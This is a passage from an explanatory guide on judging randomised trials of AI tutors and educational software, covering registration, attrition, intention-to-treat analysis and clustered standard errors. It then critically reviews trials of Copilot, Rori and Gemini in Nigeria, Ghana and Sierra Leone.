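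Eedi's explanations may be right, but the two trials could easily have been measuring the same modest effect, with the first trial's estimate higher by chance. After one year, the first trial's confidence interval ran from zero to 0.34 SD, and the second trial's estimate of 0.10 SD is well inside it.

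## Running the trial and analysing the results

A trial can still go wrong after researchers have chosen a design and a test. Pupils may not log in, control schools may skip the last test, and an analyst may leave out pupils whose results don't seem to fit. Most of these failures leave signs in the published paper, and a reader who knows the steps of a trial can often find them.

### Registering the plan

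In the Python trial, leaving out the final-year pupils raised the estimated effect from about 0.11 SD, which was not statistically significant, to a significant 0.15 SD. Every trial involves choices like this. An analyst who makes them after seeing the scores will tend to favour the product, perhaps without noticing. Pre-registration removes most of that freedom, because the team publishes its design, outcome measures and analysis plan before it knows the results.

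A useful registration states the main test and its date, which groups the team will compare, which pupils the analysis will include, how the team will handle missing scores, and any subgroups it will analyse. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Evaluators Guide* (2025) requires evaluators to register every randomised trial and publish a protocol. They submit a detailed analysis plan about three months after randomisation, before the analysis starts. The EEF keeps old versions of the protocol on its website, so anybody can see what changed.

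Goel registered the Harvard trial of Eedi in July 2026, before schools began using the product. The entry lists two main outcomes, the Star Maths score for all pupils and the difference in impact for low-income pupils. The analysis plan is not public, so when the results come out, readers will be able to check whether the team used the test it registered, but not whether it followed its plan for analysing pupils who left.

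Registration also lets readers see which planned results are still missing. Oreopoulos and Low registered two main tests for the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, but their August 2026 paper reports results from only one, the test that the district gives every term. Results from the annual state test will follow. The state test matters because Khan Academy uses scores from the district's test to choose each pupil's exercises, so practice may match the district's test more closely than the state's.

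A trial registration dated after the final test does not protect against selective reporting. A less obvious warning sign is a headline result that the registration doesn't mention or lists as one of many secondary outcomes.

The baseline test comes next, and then the draw. In the other order, adjusting for baseline scores can distort the estimate.

### Checking that pupils use the product

Once schools start using the software, the team should collect its raw usage records every week, because a summary from the supplier in July comes too late to fix any problems. The most informative figures are the share of assigned pupils who have ever logged in and the average minutes per week, with non-users counted as zero. An average for "active users" can be high even when most pupils have never opened the program.

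How hard the team should push schools to use the product depends on what the trial is testing. The Education Endowment Foundation distinguishes efficacy trials, which test whether a programme can work under the best possible conditions, from effectiveness trials, which test it under everyday conditions in many schools. In an efficacy trial, it makes sense to phone a school where nobody has logged in for a fortnight. In an effectiveness trial, the team should offer only the help that an ordinary customer would get. Otherwise the result will include the effect of support that schools would not normally receive.

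The same records can reveal contamination. In the Khanmigo trial, control pupils averaged under ten seconds a week on Khan Academy, so almost none of them were using the product. Oreopoulos and Low also checked whether control pupils did better in schools where more grades had Khanmigo. They found no sign that they did, though they could have missed a modest effect. Contamination also came from pupils moving up the school. Because the trial randomised grades rather than pupils, a quarter of the second year's control group had been in a Khanmigo grade the year before. Any lasting benefit to those pupils would make the second-year effect look too small.

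### The literacy platform that children rarely opened

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI literacy platform in American elementary schools. Every child had access to the platform, which provided the reading instruction. Some children were randomly assigned a human tutor as well, so the trials measure the effect of adding a tutor, not the effect of the platform.

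The tutors met groups of two to five children. They spent about ten minutes on a friendly check-in, supervised 15 minutes on the platform, and ended with a short reflection, but did not teach reading. Control children were supposed to work on the platform alone for the full 30 minutes. Both groups were meant to have at least two sessions a week, and the provider says benefits typically begin at around 30 minutes of use a week.

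| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Five after-school sites, grades 1 to 5 | Two schools, in school hours, grades 1 to 3 |
| Tutors | After-school staff | Middle school pupils |
| Children with a tutor / without | 84 / 90 | 36 / 145 |
| Control children who ever used the platform | 61% | 53% |
| Control group's average use per week | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra use per week with a tutor | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |
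| Extra stories read per week with a tutor | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Effect on reading score | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

The control children were supposed to use the platform for at least an hour a week, but on average they used it for a few minutes. District A's control children averaged 13 minutes in the weeks when they logged in, six times their average over all weeks. A supplier could truthfully quote the 13 minutes, but that figure leaves out the weeks when children didn't log in.

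Tutors increased use, even though they spent half of each session talking. Children with tutors read 71% more stories in District A and 80% more in District B, and both increases are statistically significant. The increase in time spent in District A falls just short of significance. Over the whole trial, tutors added only about 22 minutes of use in District A and 98 in District B.

Reading scores did not rise. The estimates are slightly negative, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.22 to 0.12 SD in District A and from −0.41 to 0.15 SD in District B. If an hour on this platform raised scores about as much as an hour of Khan Academy maths, roughly 0.005 SD, then 98 minutes would add 0.008 SD. A trial of 181 children is far too small to detect that. The results therefore don't show whether the platform teaches reading to children who use it properly. They are good evidence that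 setting time aside was not enough to get these children to use it, which matters more to a school about to pay for it.

The control children who did log in were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education, a small version of the 5 percent problem. Use also varied a lot between sites. At one after-school site, tutored children averaged 6.6 minutes a week and control children 1.1, while at another the tutored children used the platform less than the control group. In one small school, children averaged 18 minutes a week even without tutors. How each site ran its sessions seems to have mattered a good deal, but the trials can't show what the sites with higher use did differently.

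Robinson and colleagues also report where they departed from their plan, so readers can judge the changes, which seem harmless. They had registered usage and the number of stories read as the main outcomes, so they label the reading results exploratory. The pilot described in their registration did not go as planned, and they ran the study a year later in two different districts. They also used a simpler method than the registered one to fill in missing baseline scores, and checked that this didn't change the findings.

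### Chasing the final tests

Attrition is the loss of pupils or schools before the final test. It makes a trial less precise, and it can undo the randomisation if different kinds of pupils go missing from the two groups.

The What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Standards Brief for Attrition* gives an example with 100 pupils, 50 in each group. The product group loses ten pupils and the control group loses five. Overall attrition is 15%, and differential attrition, the difference between the groups' attrition rates, is 10 percentage points.

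Suppose the product has no effect and both groups would have averaged 50 points, with a standard deviation of 20. If the ten pupils missing from the product group would have averaged 40 points, the remaining 40 pupils average 52.5. If the control group's five missing pupils were typical, its average stays at 50. The product then appears to add 2.5 points, or 0.125 SD, which is more than most good school programmes achieve.

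Pupils whose scores are missing tend to differ from other pupils. In *Missing, presumed different*, Weidmann and Miratrix studied trials from the EEF's archive and found some evidence against the common assumption that scores go missing at random. Missing scores seemed to be a bigger problem in the groups that got the programme. They recommend testing how much a trial's result would change under the patterns of missing scores found in real trials.

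It is better to prevent missing test scores than to adjust for them afterwards. Evaluators for the EEF send weekly progress reports during testing, so that somebody notices an untested school while there is still time to visit. Absent pupils need a catch-up sitting. If the team pays schools for taking part, it should hold back some of the money until after the last test. The most useful rule is probably that pupils still sit the test if their school stops using the product, because the school is still in the trial. Using a test that every pupil takes anyway also helps. In the Khanmigo trial, the district tested both groups on the same schedule, and missing scores in the last term were not significantly related to whether pupils had been assigned the product (p = 0.75).

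Two published standards set limits on attrition. The What Works Clearinghouse judges overall and differential attrition together, using a conservative limit for programmes that could affect who drops out and a liberal limit for those that probably don't. The example of 15% overall attrition and a 10-point difference between groups passes the liberal limit but fails the conservative one. A trial with high attrition can't get the top rating, and it can get the middle one only if the remaining pupils were similar at baseline or the analysis adjusts for the differences.

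The Education Endowment Foundation's *Classification of the security of findings from EEF evaluations* (2019) rates the security of findings from zero to five padlocks and, for attrition, counts only the overall rate.

| Padlocks | Pupils lost | Smallest detectable effect at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 0.20 SD or less |
| 4 | 11–20% | 0.21–0.29 |
| 3 | 21–30% | 0.30–0.39 |
| 2 | 31–40% | 0.40–0.49 |
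| 1 | 41–50% | 0.50–0.59 |
| 0 | over 50% | 0.60 or more |

The EEF starts a trial's padlock rating at the lowest of its scores for design, detectable effect and attrition, and a randomised trial scores five for design. Reviewers can then take off up to two padlocks for other problems. The attrition score ignores differences in losses between the groups, so a trial that loses 15% of each group gets four padlocks, as does one that loses 20% of one group and 10% of the other. The EEF's reason is fair, since equal losses can still leave groups that differ in ways nobody measured, such as motivation. But unequal losses should worry readers more, so a paper should report the attrition in each group.

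On this scale, Eedi's 2026 trial of AI tutors, in which 916 of 1,179 pupils took both tests, could earn at most three padlocks, or two if 1,525 pupils were randomised. Eedi's two-year platform trial, which kept about a third of its pupils, would earn none. Even a trial with five padlocks may be uninformative, because a trial can earn five without being able to detect effects smaller than 0.20 SD, and the typical effect of a school programme is half that size.

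### Analysing pupils as assigned

The main analysis should compare the groups as they were randomised. The EQUATOR Network's *Definition of who is included in each analysis*, part of the reporting guidance for medical trials, requires an intention-to-treat analysis to include everyone who was randomised and to keep them in their assigned group. Pupils assigned to the product group therefore still count in it even if they never opened the software.

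This feels wrong to many people, who would rather know what the product did for those who used it, but dropping the non-users doesn't answer that question. In the invented year group, chance assigned a program to 50 keen pupils and 50 others, and 40 of the keen pupils and ten of the others used it. The program added 2 points for each user, so the assigned group averaged 51 against the control group's 50. Without the 50 non-users, the assigned group averages 58, and the program appears to add 8 points, or 0.40 SD. This overstates the effect because 40 of the 50 remaining pupils are keen, compared with half of the control group.

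The What Works Clearinghouse calls a trial "compromised" if its analysis leaves out pupils who used the product too little or schools that ran it badly, and reviews it as a non-randomised study.

Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the participation rate can give a valid estimate of the effect on participants. Suppose a trial finds an intention-to-treat effect of 0.06 SD, and 60% of the assigned pupils took part, while no control pupils did. If the other 40% gained nothing, the participants must have gained 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.10 SD on average. In the year group, the same calculation gives 1 point ÷ 50% = 2 points, which is correct. If some control pupils get the product too, the divisor is the difference in participation rates between the two groups, as in an encouragement design.

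The calculation assumes that being assigned the product affects scores only by getting pupils to take part. If a teacher also changes lessons for the whole class, and this raises the non-participants' scores by 0.03 SD, the participants gained 0.08 SD rather than 0.10. Defining "participants" as pupils who passed some threshold of use almost certainly violates the assumption, because pupils just below the threshold will have learned something too.

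Scaling up the effect doesn't make it more certain. If the margin of error on 0.06 is 0.05 either way, the margin on 0.10 is about 0.08, and the evidence that the effect differs from zero is just as strong as before. A head teacher buying for a whole school should look first at the 0.06, unless there is reason to expect higher participation than in the trial.

### Pupils who leave a programme

This problem is harder in remedial classes, because pupils who do well leave them. In an invented example, 100 pupils in each group start remedial maths and leave when they score 50. Without the product, 40 pupils in each group would score 40 points, another 40 would score 46, and 20 would score 52. The product raises every pupil's score by 4 points.

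In the control group, only the top 20 leave, and the 80 who stay average 43. In the product group, the middle 40 also reach 50 and leave, so only the weakest 40 stay, and they average 44. Comparing only the pupils still in class gives a gain of 1 point instead of 4, and this comparison leaves out more pupils as the product helps more of them reach 50.

The Khanmigo trial took place in remedial lessons, so it could easily have lost pupils from its sample when they went back to ordinary lessons. Oreopoulos and Low prevented this with a rule they call "once-in, always-in", which kept any pupil who had ever entered the remedial programme in the sample for every later term with test scores. By the last term, 40% of the sample had left the remedial lessons.

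They also tried analysing only the pupils still in remedial lessons. In the full sample, pupils assigned to Khanmigo started each term 0.044 SD behind the control pupils in maths, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.22). Among those still in remedial lessons, the gap was 0.088 SD (p = 0.005). The estimated effect of Khanmigo was almost the same in both samples, so the choice of sample made little difference here. But adjusting for baseline scores can't fully correct a comparison limited to the remaining pupils, because two pupils with the same starting score may respond differently to the product, and those who respond best leave remedial lessons first.

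Keeping pupils who have left in the analysis shrinks the average effect towards zero, because they no longer use the product. Scaling by participation corrects for this if the benefit stops when pupils leave. If they keep some of the benefit, the scaled figure is too high, and Oreopoulos and Low describe it as an upper bound.

New pupils also joined the remedial lessons after the draw, when staff knew which grades had Khanmigo. The What Works Clearinghouse warns about such "joiners", because a counsellor might steer a struggling child towards the new program. In the first year, the Khanmigo grades had 25 to 30% more remedial pupils than the control grades. Oreopoulos and Low attributed this mostly to the draw, which happened to assign Khanmigo to more of the higher grades, where remedial classes were larger. The two groups had similar baseline scores, and the gap in pupil numbers closed in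 the second year, which supports their explanation.

### Matching the analysis to the draw

When a trial randomises whole classes or year groups, the analysis has to treat them as the units. Treating each pupil as an independent draw makes the standard error too small. With classes of 30 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the standard error is about half the size it should be, and a product with no effect would produce a "significant" result 32% of the time instead of 5%. With the same correlation and year groups of 168 pupils, as in the Harvard trial of Eedi, the figure would be 64%. A paper that reports thousands of pupils and a tiny p-value, but not the number of classes or schools, may have made this mistake.

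The simplest correct method is to calculate one average for each cluster and compare those averages. Most researchers instead use cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for similarities between pupils in the same cluster. These errors can still be too small when there are few clusters. Oreopoulos and Low, who had 53 clusters, also ran a "wild cluster bootstrap". In this test, a computer creates many artificial sets of results in which the product has no effect, by randomly flipping the sign of the unexplained part of the scores for whole clusters at a time. It then counts how often these results are as extreme as the real one. The p-value from this test was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the Khanmigo result is less secure than the word "significant" suggests.

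The analysis should also account for differences in children's chances of being assigned a tutor. In District B of the literacy trial, one school gave a tutor to 12 of its 25 children, and the other to 24 of its 156. Children at the first school used the platform far more, with or without tutors, and they made up a third of the district's tutored children but only 9% of the untutored ones. Comparing all tutored children in the district with all the others therefore overstates the effect, giving a gap of nearly 8 minutes a week. Robinson and colleagues compared children within the same school and grade and estimated 4.4 minutes.

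The effect size also depends on which standard deviation (SD) the difference in scores is divided by. The Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that funds trials of programmes to keep young people out of violence, says in its *YEF Analysis Guidance* (2026) to use the SD based on the full variation in scores. Some analysts use only the variation left after adjusting for baseline scores, which makes the effect look larger. If baseline scores explain 60% of the variance, the same gain is reported as 0.16 SD instead of 0.10.

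### Several outcomes and subgroups

A team that measures three outcomes in four subgroups runs 12 tests. If the product does nothing and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them is significant at the 5% level. The team might then wrongly report, for example, that the product helps girls with fractions.

The main remedy is to name one or two main outcomes in advance and treat results on the rest as ideas to test in the next trial. If a team needs several main outcomes, it should require stronger evidence for each, for instance by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. Goel names only three subgroups in advance: low-income status, baseline attainment and year group. The EEF's padlocks normally apply only to the main outcome, so a trial's five-padlock rating doesn't cover its subgroup results.

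Comparing two subgroups by which one reached significance is also a mistake. If the effect is 0.12 SD for girls and 0.06 SD for boys, each with a margin of error of 0.10, the girls' result is significant and the boys' is not. But the difference between them is 0.06 with a margin of error of 0.14, so the trial has not shown that the effects differ. When pupils are randomised individually, detecting a difference between two equal-sized subgroups takes four times as many pupils as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between kinds of pupils, but they point out that they could rule out only large ones.

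### When the supplier pays

Wolf and colleagues found that evaluations report larger effects when developers carry them out or commission them than when they are independent. According to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, which covered an early version of their work, they analysed roughly 170 reading and maths studies in the clearinghouse's archive. A summary from St. Cloud State University reports that benefits were 70% larger in insider research than in independent research. At that rate, a product with an effect of 0.10 SD in an independent study would show 0.17 SD in the company's own. American companies have a strong reason to want a good result, because federal law requires low-achieving schools that use certain improvement funds to pick programs with positive evidence.

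Wolf thinks one cause is that companies keep quiet about bad results, and speculates that they may "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". Kappan, an education magazine, lists two more suggested causes, which are leaving out pupils who are unlikely to benefit and using tests the researchers made themselves. All three practices can inflate the reported effect without anyone falsifying results.

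It would be unreasonable to ignore every trial that a supplier pays for, since few others have a reason to pay. Who controls the work matters more. The EEF appoints an independent evaluator by competition. The evaluator collects the data and writes the report, and the organisation that runs the programme can comment on drafts. A supplier could copy much of this in a contract. The evaluator would carry out the randomisation, receive the raw usage records, hold the test data and have the right to publish without the supplier's approval. The supplier would see the draft only to correct factual errors, and the evaluator's fee should not depend on the result. If a company's own staff did the analysis, readers should look for a public plan and data that outsiders can check.

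### Results that never appear

A company that runs five trials and publishes only the best one can mislead people even if that trial is flawless. Evidence on how often this happens in education is mixed. The Texas Center for Learning Disabilities' *Differences Between Published and Unpublished Effect Sizes* (2017) summarises a study by Polanin and colleagues, in which published studies reported effects 0.18 SD larger on average than unpublished ones. That gap is nearly twice the typical effect of a school programme, though published studies may differ from unpublished ones in other ways.

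*Characterizing the File Drawer* (2026) is more encouraging. Its researchers searched trial registries, funders' records and other sources for unreported trials of programmes that work through parents. Trial teams had written up most of the test-score results that were not statistically significant. The average effect on test scores was 0.05 SD after correcting for the missing studies. However, the search could only find trials that had left some record. A company's internal trial of a chatbot usually leaves none, so more of those probably go unreported.

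Publishing every trial means publishing many uninteresting results. Schools Week's *Most EEF trials don't tell us anything, say researchers* reports that 55% of 82 EEF trials were inconclusive. The EEF replied that such trials still help expose programmes that falsely claim to raise results. Critics could calculate the 55% figure only because the EEF publishes its failures, and no comparable figure exists for the companies that sell AI tutors. Registration at least leaves a public record that a trial took place, so people can ask what happened to it.

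### Reading a supplier's claim

Suppose a company advertises that "pupils who completed the programme made four extra months' progress". Perhaps only one pupil in 20 completed it. On the EEF's scale, four months means at least 0.27 SD, about as much as human tutoring, so the details of the claim are worth checking. A company that ran a good trial should easily be able to say how many pupils completed the programme.

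| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Did chance decide who got the product? | The comparison is with a national average, or with pupils who chose not to use it |
| What did the control group do? | Nobody describes it |
| Does the result cover everyone assigned to the product? | It covers "active users", "completers" or schools that "implemented well" |
| How much did the average pupil use it, counting non-users? | Only the use of active pupils appears |
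| Who wrote the test, and did pupils sit it without the product? | The scores come from the product itself |
| How many pupils and schools started, and how many took the final test, in each group? | Only the final number appears |
| How many classes or schools entered the draw? | Thousands of pupils, but no number of classes or schools |
| What is the effect in SD, with its margin of error? | Only months, percentages or "significant improvement" |
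| Is there a registration from before the results, with the same main outcome? | None, or the headline comes from a subgroup it doesn't mention |
| Who paid, who analysed the data, and could the company have stopped publication? | The company did all the work and has published only successes |
| Is the version on sale the one in the trial? | The model or its rules for giving answers have changed since |

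## Learning gains found in Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone

Three trials in West Africa have reported gains of 0.26 to 0.36 SD from AI tutors, about the average gain from human tutoring. In Nigeria, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues tested an after-school English programme for the World Bank (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). In Ghana, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues tested Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp (*Effective and Scalable Math Support*, 2024). Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone of Gemini's Guided Learning mode in ordinary maths lessons.

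| | Nigeria | Ghana | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2024 | February–August 2023 | October–December 2025 |
| Units in the draw | 1,328 pupils in 9 schools | 11 schools | 48 classes in 12 schools |
| Pupils in the main result | 654 | 477 | 1,423 |
| Control group | Nothing extra | Study hall without Rori | Ordinary maths lessons |
| Time with the tool | 18 hours offered, about 13 attended | One hour a week | 12 hours requested, about 15 used |
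| Test | Written for the trial: English, AI and digital skills | 35 questions on primary-school maths | Written for the trial by an outside company |
| Effect | 0.31 SD (English alone 0.24) | 0.36 SD | 0.26 SD |

### Nigeria: English after school with Copilot

De Simone and colleagues invited first-year senior secondary pupils, aged about 15, at nine public schools in Benin City to join an after-school programme. About half signed up, and a computer randomly chose 657 of the 1,328 volunteers to take part. Twice a week for six weeks, these pupils spent 90 minutes in a computer lab, two to a computer, using Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt on a topic from that term's English syllabus and walked around to keep them on task. The prompts were meant to make Copilot explain and ask questions instead of giving answers.

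The gain of 0.31 SD was measured on a paper test at the end of the programme. Some of the questions were about AI and computers, which the programme taught and the control group had less chance to learn, so the English gain of 0.24 SD is the more useful figure. Pupils in the programme also scored 0.21 SD higher on their schools' own end-of-year English exam. Because that exam covered the whole year's work, it is the best evidence that the gain was not limited to the topics in the sessions.

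The trial's biggest weakness is attrition. Only 64% of the programme group and 50% of the control group took the final test, and the main estimate uses fewer than half of the pupils who entered the draw. The trial would earn one padlock at best on the Education Endowment Foundation's scale.

De Simone and colleagues used "Lee bounds" to check how much this could matter. This method removes the surplus of tested pupils from the group that lost fewer. Removing the highest scorers gives a pessimistic estimate, and removing the lowest scorers gives an optimistic one. They report a range of 0.26 to 0.33 SD. But the surplus is about 92 of the 422 tested pupils in the programme group. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, removing the top 92 would lower that group's average by nearly 0.4 SD, enough to eliminate the whole effect. The published range is so narrow that the calculation probably started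 from only some of the pupils in the draw.

The result also depends on one large school. Without it, the effect on the total score falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is no longer significant at the 5% level. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and doesn't normally halve it. The effect in that school must have been around 0.6 or 0.7 SD, so something there, perhaps an unusually good teacher, may have made a large difference.

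Other problems would have made the effect look smaller than it was. Some control pupils attended the sessions because teachers were unwilling to turn them away, and many pupils struggled to create accounts in the first weeks.

### Ghana: Rori on WhatsApp

Rori has over 500 short maths lessons, each with a brief explanation and practice questions. A pupil who gets stuck sees a hint and then a worked solution. Rising Academies, a network of schools, created Rori, runs the 11 schools in the trial and employs at least one of the researchers. Pupils at five of the schools had a phone to use Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, a period for independent work. Pupils at the other six had study hall without Rori.

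All pupils took the same 35-question test in February and again in August 2023. The control group improved by 2.12 questions and the Rori group by 5.13. The difference of three questions is 0.36 SD.

Henkel and colleagues report that the probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 0.1%. However, they analysed the 477 pupils as if each had been randomised individually, when the trial randomised only 11 schools. The intraclass correlation in these schools' baseline scores was 0.09. If it was similar for the gains, the standard error should be about 2.2 times as large. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about zero to 0.7 SD, and the result would be of borderline statistical significance.

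The Rori schools also lost more pupils before the second test, 30% against 20%, and the pupils who left had lower scores at the start. Henkel and colleagues argue that this can't affect the result because they compared each pupil's growth, but that is true only if the missing pupils would have improved as much as those who stayed.

The test covered maths from grades 3 to 5, though some of the pupils were in grade 8. A few had perfect scores at the start, so their scores couldn't rise, which would make Rori look less effective than it is. Rori may also work only for easier maths. Hannah Horne-Robinson explains in Fischer (2025), *5 Questions With The Developers Of The Math Chatbot Rori*, that some users chose topics that were far too easy because they liked quick praise, and that the team has since made the choice of level more prescriptive.

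It is also unclear how much AI the trial tested. Rori used language models partly to interpret what pupils typed. According to *Detecting Student Intent for Chat-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025), new users did not get conversations about confidence and study habits before their maths practice until 2024, after the trial. The 2023 version was probably more like older practice software with a chat window than like Khanmigo.

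### Sierra Leone: Gemini in maths lessons

Google ran this trial in 12 government-supported schools with Fab AI, which led the evaluation. Within each school and grade, a computer assigned half of the grade 7 and 8 maths classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils had to be at least 13. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Partway through, Google updated the model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro and treated the update as part of normal use.

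This is the strongest of the three designs. All the teachers had the same training before the random draw, and many taught both kinds of class. Another company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the test and scored it without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half of the test questions covered the trial period's topics and the other half broader maths. Only 8% of the pupils who took the first test missed the second.

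The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Without adjusting for baseline scores, the effect is 0.22 SD and not significant. The adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classes happened to start 0.17 SD behind. But any estimate below about 0.23 SD would not have been significant, so the 0.26 SD estimate may well exaggerate the true benefit.

Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered the trial before it began, in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*. The change log of the AEA RCT Registry (2026) shows a cut from 81 classes to 48 and a rise in the minimum detectable effect from 0.20 to 0.26 SD. Both changes were entered in January 2026, after the final test. Google left out classes with many pupils under 13, which may explain the cut.

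The estimated effect was about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but −0.08 SD in grade 7. The grade 7 estimate comes from only 16 classes, too few to show that Gemini did harm, but there is no sign that it helped those pupils. Pupils who started with better maths scores also gained more. Eleven teachers described pupils who struggled to read or write well enough to use Gemini, which is a plausible reason for both patterns.

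Google's researchers recorded 113,344 messages and used another Gemini model to classify them. In its classification, only 5% of the messages came from conversations in which pupils mainly wanted answers, and Gemini gave direct solutions in 2% of its replies. This suggests that the tool behaved as intended, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the conversations caused the gain. Pupils shared devices, and different pairs used the same device in different lessons, so the researchers couldn't match a conversation to anyone's test score. A seating plan and a log-in for each pair would have solved much of this problem, and Google plans to link conversations to scores in later trials.

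### Is it the AI, the extra time or the teacher?

In Nigeria, the programme group got up to 18 more hours of English than the control group. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time alone explains the gain, because human tutoring has little effect in large groups. Their estimate that an ordinary school year in Nigeria adds about 0.16 SD partly supports this. If pupils have, say, 144 hours of English a year, another 13 hours of ordinary lessons would add about 0.01 SD.

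But unlike in ordinary lessons, the pupils had volunteered, the teachers had just had three days of training, and each session had a prepared guide to one topic in the syllabus. Pupils learn so little from ordinary teaching in these schools that a well-planned revision class might do far better even without a chatbot. De Simone and colleagues accept that extra groups would be needed to separate the effect of the added time from that of the conversations with Copilot. They also suggest a group with one-to-one human tutoring, which would show whether Copilot is as good as a tutor but not whether it adds anything to the sessions.

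Older software has produced similar gains without a language model. An after-school programme in India that used adaptive practice software raised scores by 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi in four and a half months, according to De Simone and colleagues. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found that gains with Khanmigo were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

In Ghana, both groups spent the same time at school, but the Rori group had an extra hour of maths a week in place of general study. Some of its gain may therefore come from the extra maths time, which control pupils spent on other subjects that the trial didn't test.

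The Sierra Leone trial mostly avoids the problem of extra teaching time, because the Gemini lessons replaced ordinary maths lessons. However, some classes used Gemini for more than 24 hours, which is the total for four 45-minute lessons a week over eight weeks, so they must have used it in practically every maths lesson or had extra ones. Differences between teachers are also less likely to explain the gains than in Nigeria. But the Gemini classes had pair work, new devices and a set lesson structure as well as AI. Teachers also said pupils ran to lessons, and this excitement might wear off.

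Some events during the trial would have shrunk the measured effect. One control-class teacher organised extra lessons to help pupils keep up. Thirteen teachers described planning lessons with Gemini, though Google had asked them not to use it outside the chosen classes. Better lesson notes could easily have reached control pupils as a result.

Each trial would have needed at least one more group to isolate the AI.

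| Trial | What the AI group had and the control group didn't | Extra group that would isolate the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | More English, trained teachers, prepared topics, computers, Copilot | The same sessions, teachers and topics, with printed exercises instead of Copilot |
| Ghana | An hour of maths a week, a phone, Rori | The same hour and exercises on a phone, with buttons and fixed hints instead of chat |
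| Sierra Leone | Structured lessons, pair work, devices, Gemini | The same structured lessons in pairs, with ordinary exercises on the devices |

Including these groups would require many classes, because the difference between them and the AI group would probably be small. Under the Sierra Leone trial's assumptions, detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between two versions of the lesson would take more than 300 classes.

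The gains may also depend on the guidance that comes with the AI. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment at the University of Nottingham in which 572 students studied Esperanto for the same length of time. Compared with students who could only browse the web, those with ChatGPT scored only 0.09 SD higher, while those with ChatGPT and a short note on how to learn with it scored 0.86 SD higher. The test came straight after one session, so the size of that gain is weak evidence about schools. Still, teachers in the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials provided similar guidance, and a government that bought only the chatbot should not expect the same results.

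### How a few weeks became years of schooling

De Simone and colleagues equate the Nigerian gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The lower figure is the English gain of 0.24 SD divided by the 0.16 SD they estimate pupils learn in a year. The upper figure uses the 0.31 SD gain in the total score, which includes questions about AI and computers. Ordinary schooling teaches little about AI, so converting gains in AI knowledge into years of schooling makes no sense.

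Google equates the Sierra Leone result to 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress. Dividing the effect size, 0.258, by 0.21 and by 0.15 gives those figures. Evans and Yuan estimated that range, 0.15 to 0.21, for a year's progress in literacy, but the trial was in maths.

Henkel and colleagues instead compared the Rori group with their own control group. The difference of three questions was more than the control group's improvement, so they describe the gain as about an extra year of learning. But the control pupils' lessons covered their own grades, while the test covered grades 3 to 5, so their improvement on it is a poor measure of what they learned in a year. In Sierra Leone, the same method would put the Gemini classes an absurd 37 or so terms ahead, because the control classes improved by only 0.007 SD over the term.

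On the Education Endowment Foundation's scale, by contrast, the Nigerian English gain of 0.24 SD is three months of progress. It is enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. That is a good result for 13 hours, but it does not mean that the pupils covered the next year and a half of the English syllabus.

De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. They got the top figure by multiplying the estimated gain of 0.031 SD per session by 72 sessions. No pupil in the trial had more than 12 sessions, so there is no evidence that the 60th would help as much as the tenth. The top figure is also about as large as Bloom's "2 sigma" effect, and a projection of that size is itself a good reason for doubt.

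### The benefit-cost ratio

According to De Simone and colleagues, the Nigerian programme's benefits were 161 to 260 times its cost. They calculated this in four steps:

1. Nigeria has no suitable data on how literacy affects pay, so they used a Kenyan estimate. It implies that a gain of 0.24 SD in English raises wages by 14%.
2. They applied the 14% to average income per person, counting either 46.5% or 74.8% of income as pay. That gives an extra $392 or $630 a year.
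3. They added this up over 40 years of work from the age of 20, reducing future income by 3% a year. The total is $7,767 or $12,517 per pupil.
4. They divided by the programme's cost of $48 per pupil.

The wage calculation assumes that a gain measured within days of the last session lasts until retirement. If half of it fades before pupils start work, the ratio halves. De Simone and colleagues allow for fading only in a separate calculation, in which the programme is worth 0.9 years of high-quality schooling if the effect lasts for the rest of school but 0.3 if it lasts one year. The Kenyan estimate is another weak point, because estimates of this kind usually compare adults who read well with adults who don't, and those adults also differ in schooling and family background.

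The calculation also seems to mix two kinds of dollars. The $392 and $630 follow exactly from an average income of $6,020, which the paper gives in purchasing-power dollars. These adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, so incomes there look much larger than at market exchange rates. The $48 cost is in ordinary dollars, converted at 1,400 naira each. If incomes at the market rate were a quarter as large, the ratio would fall by three-quarters, to between about 40 and 65, which would still be excellent value.

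The $48 also excludes electricity and school buildings, and the researchers picked schools that already had computer labs. A school without a lab would pay a lot more. De Simone and colleagues advise using such figures to rank programmes, not as exact amounts.

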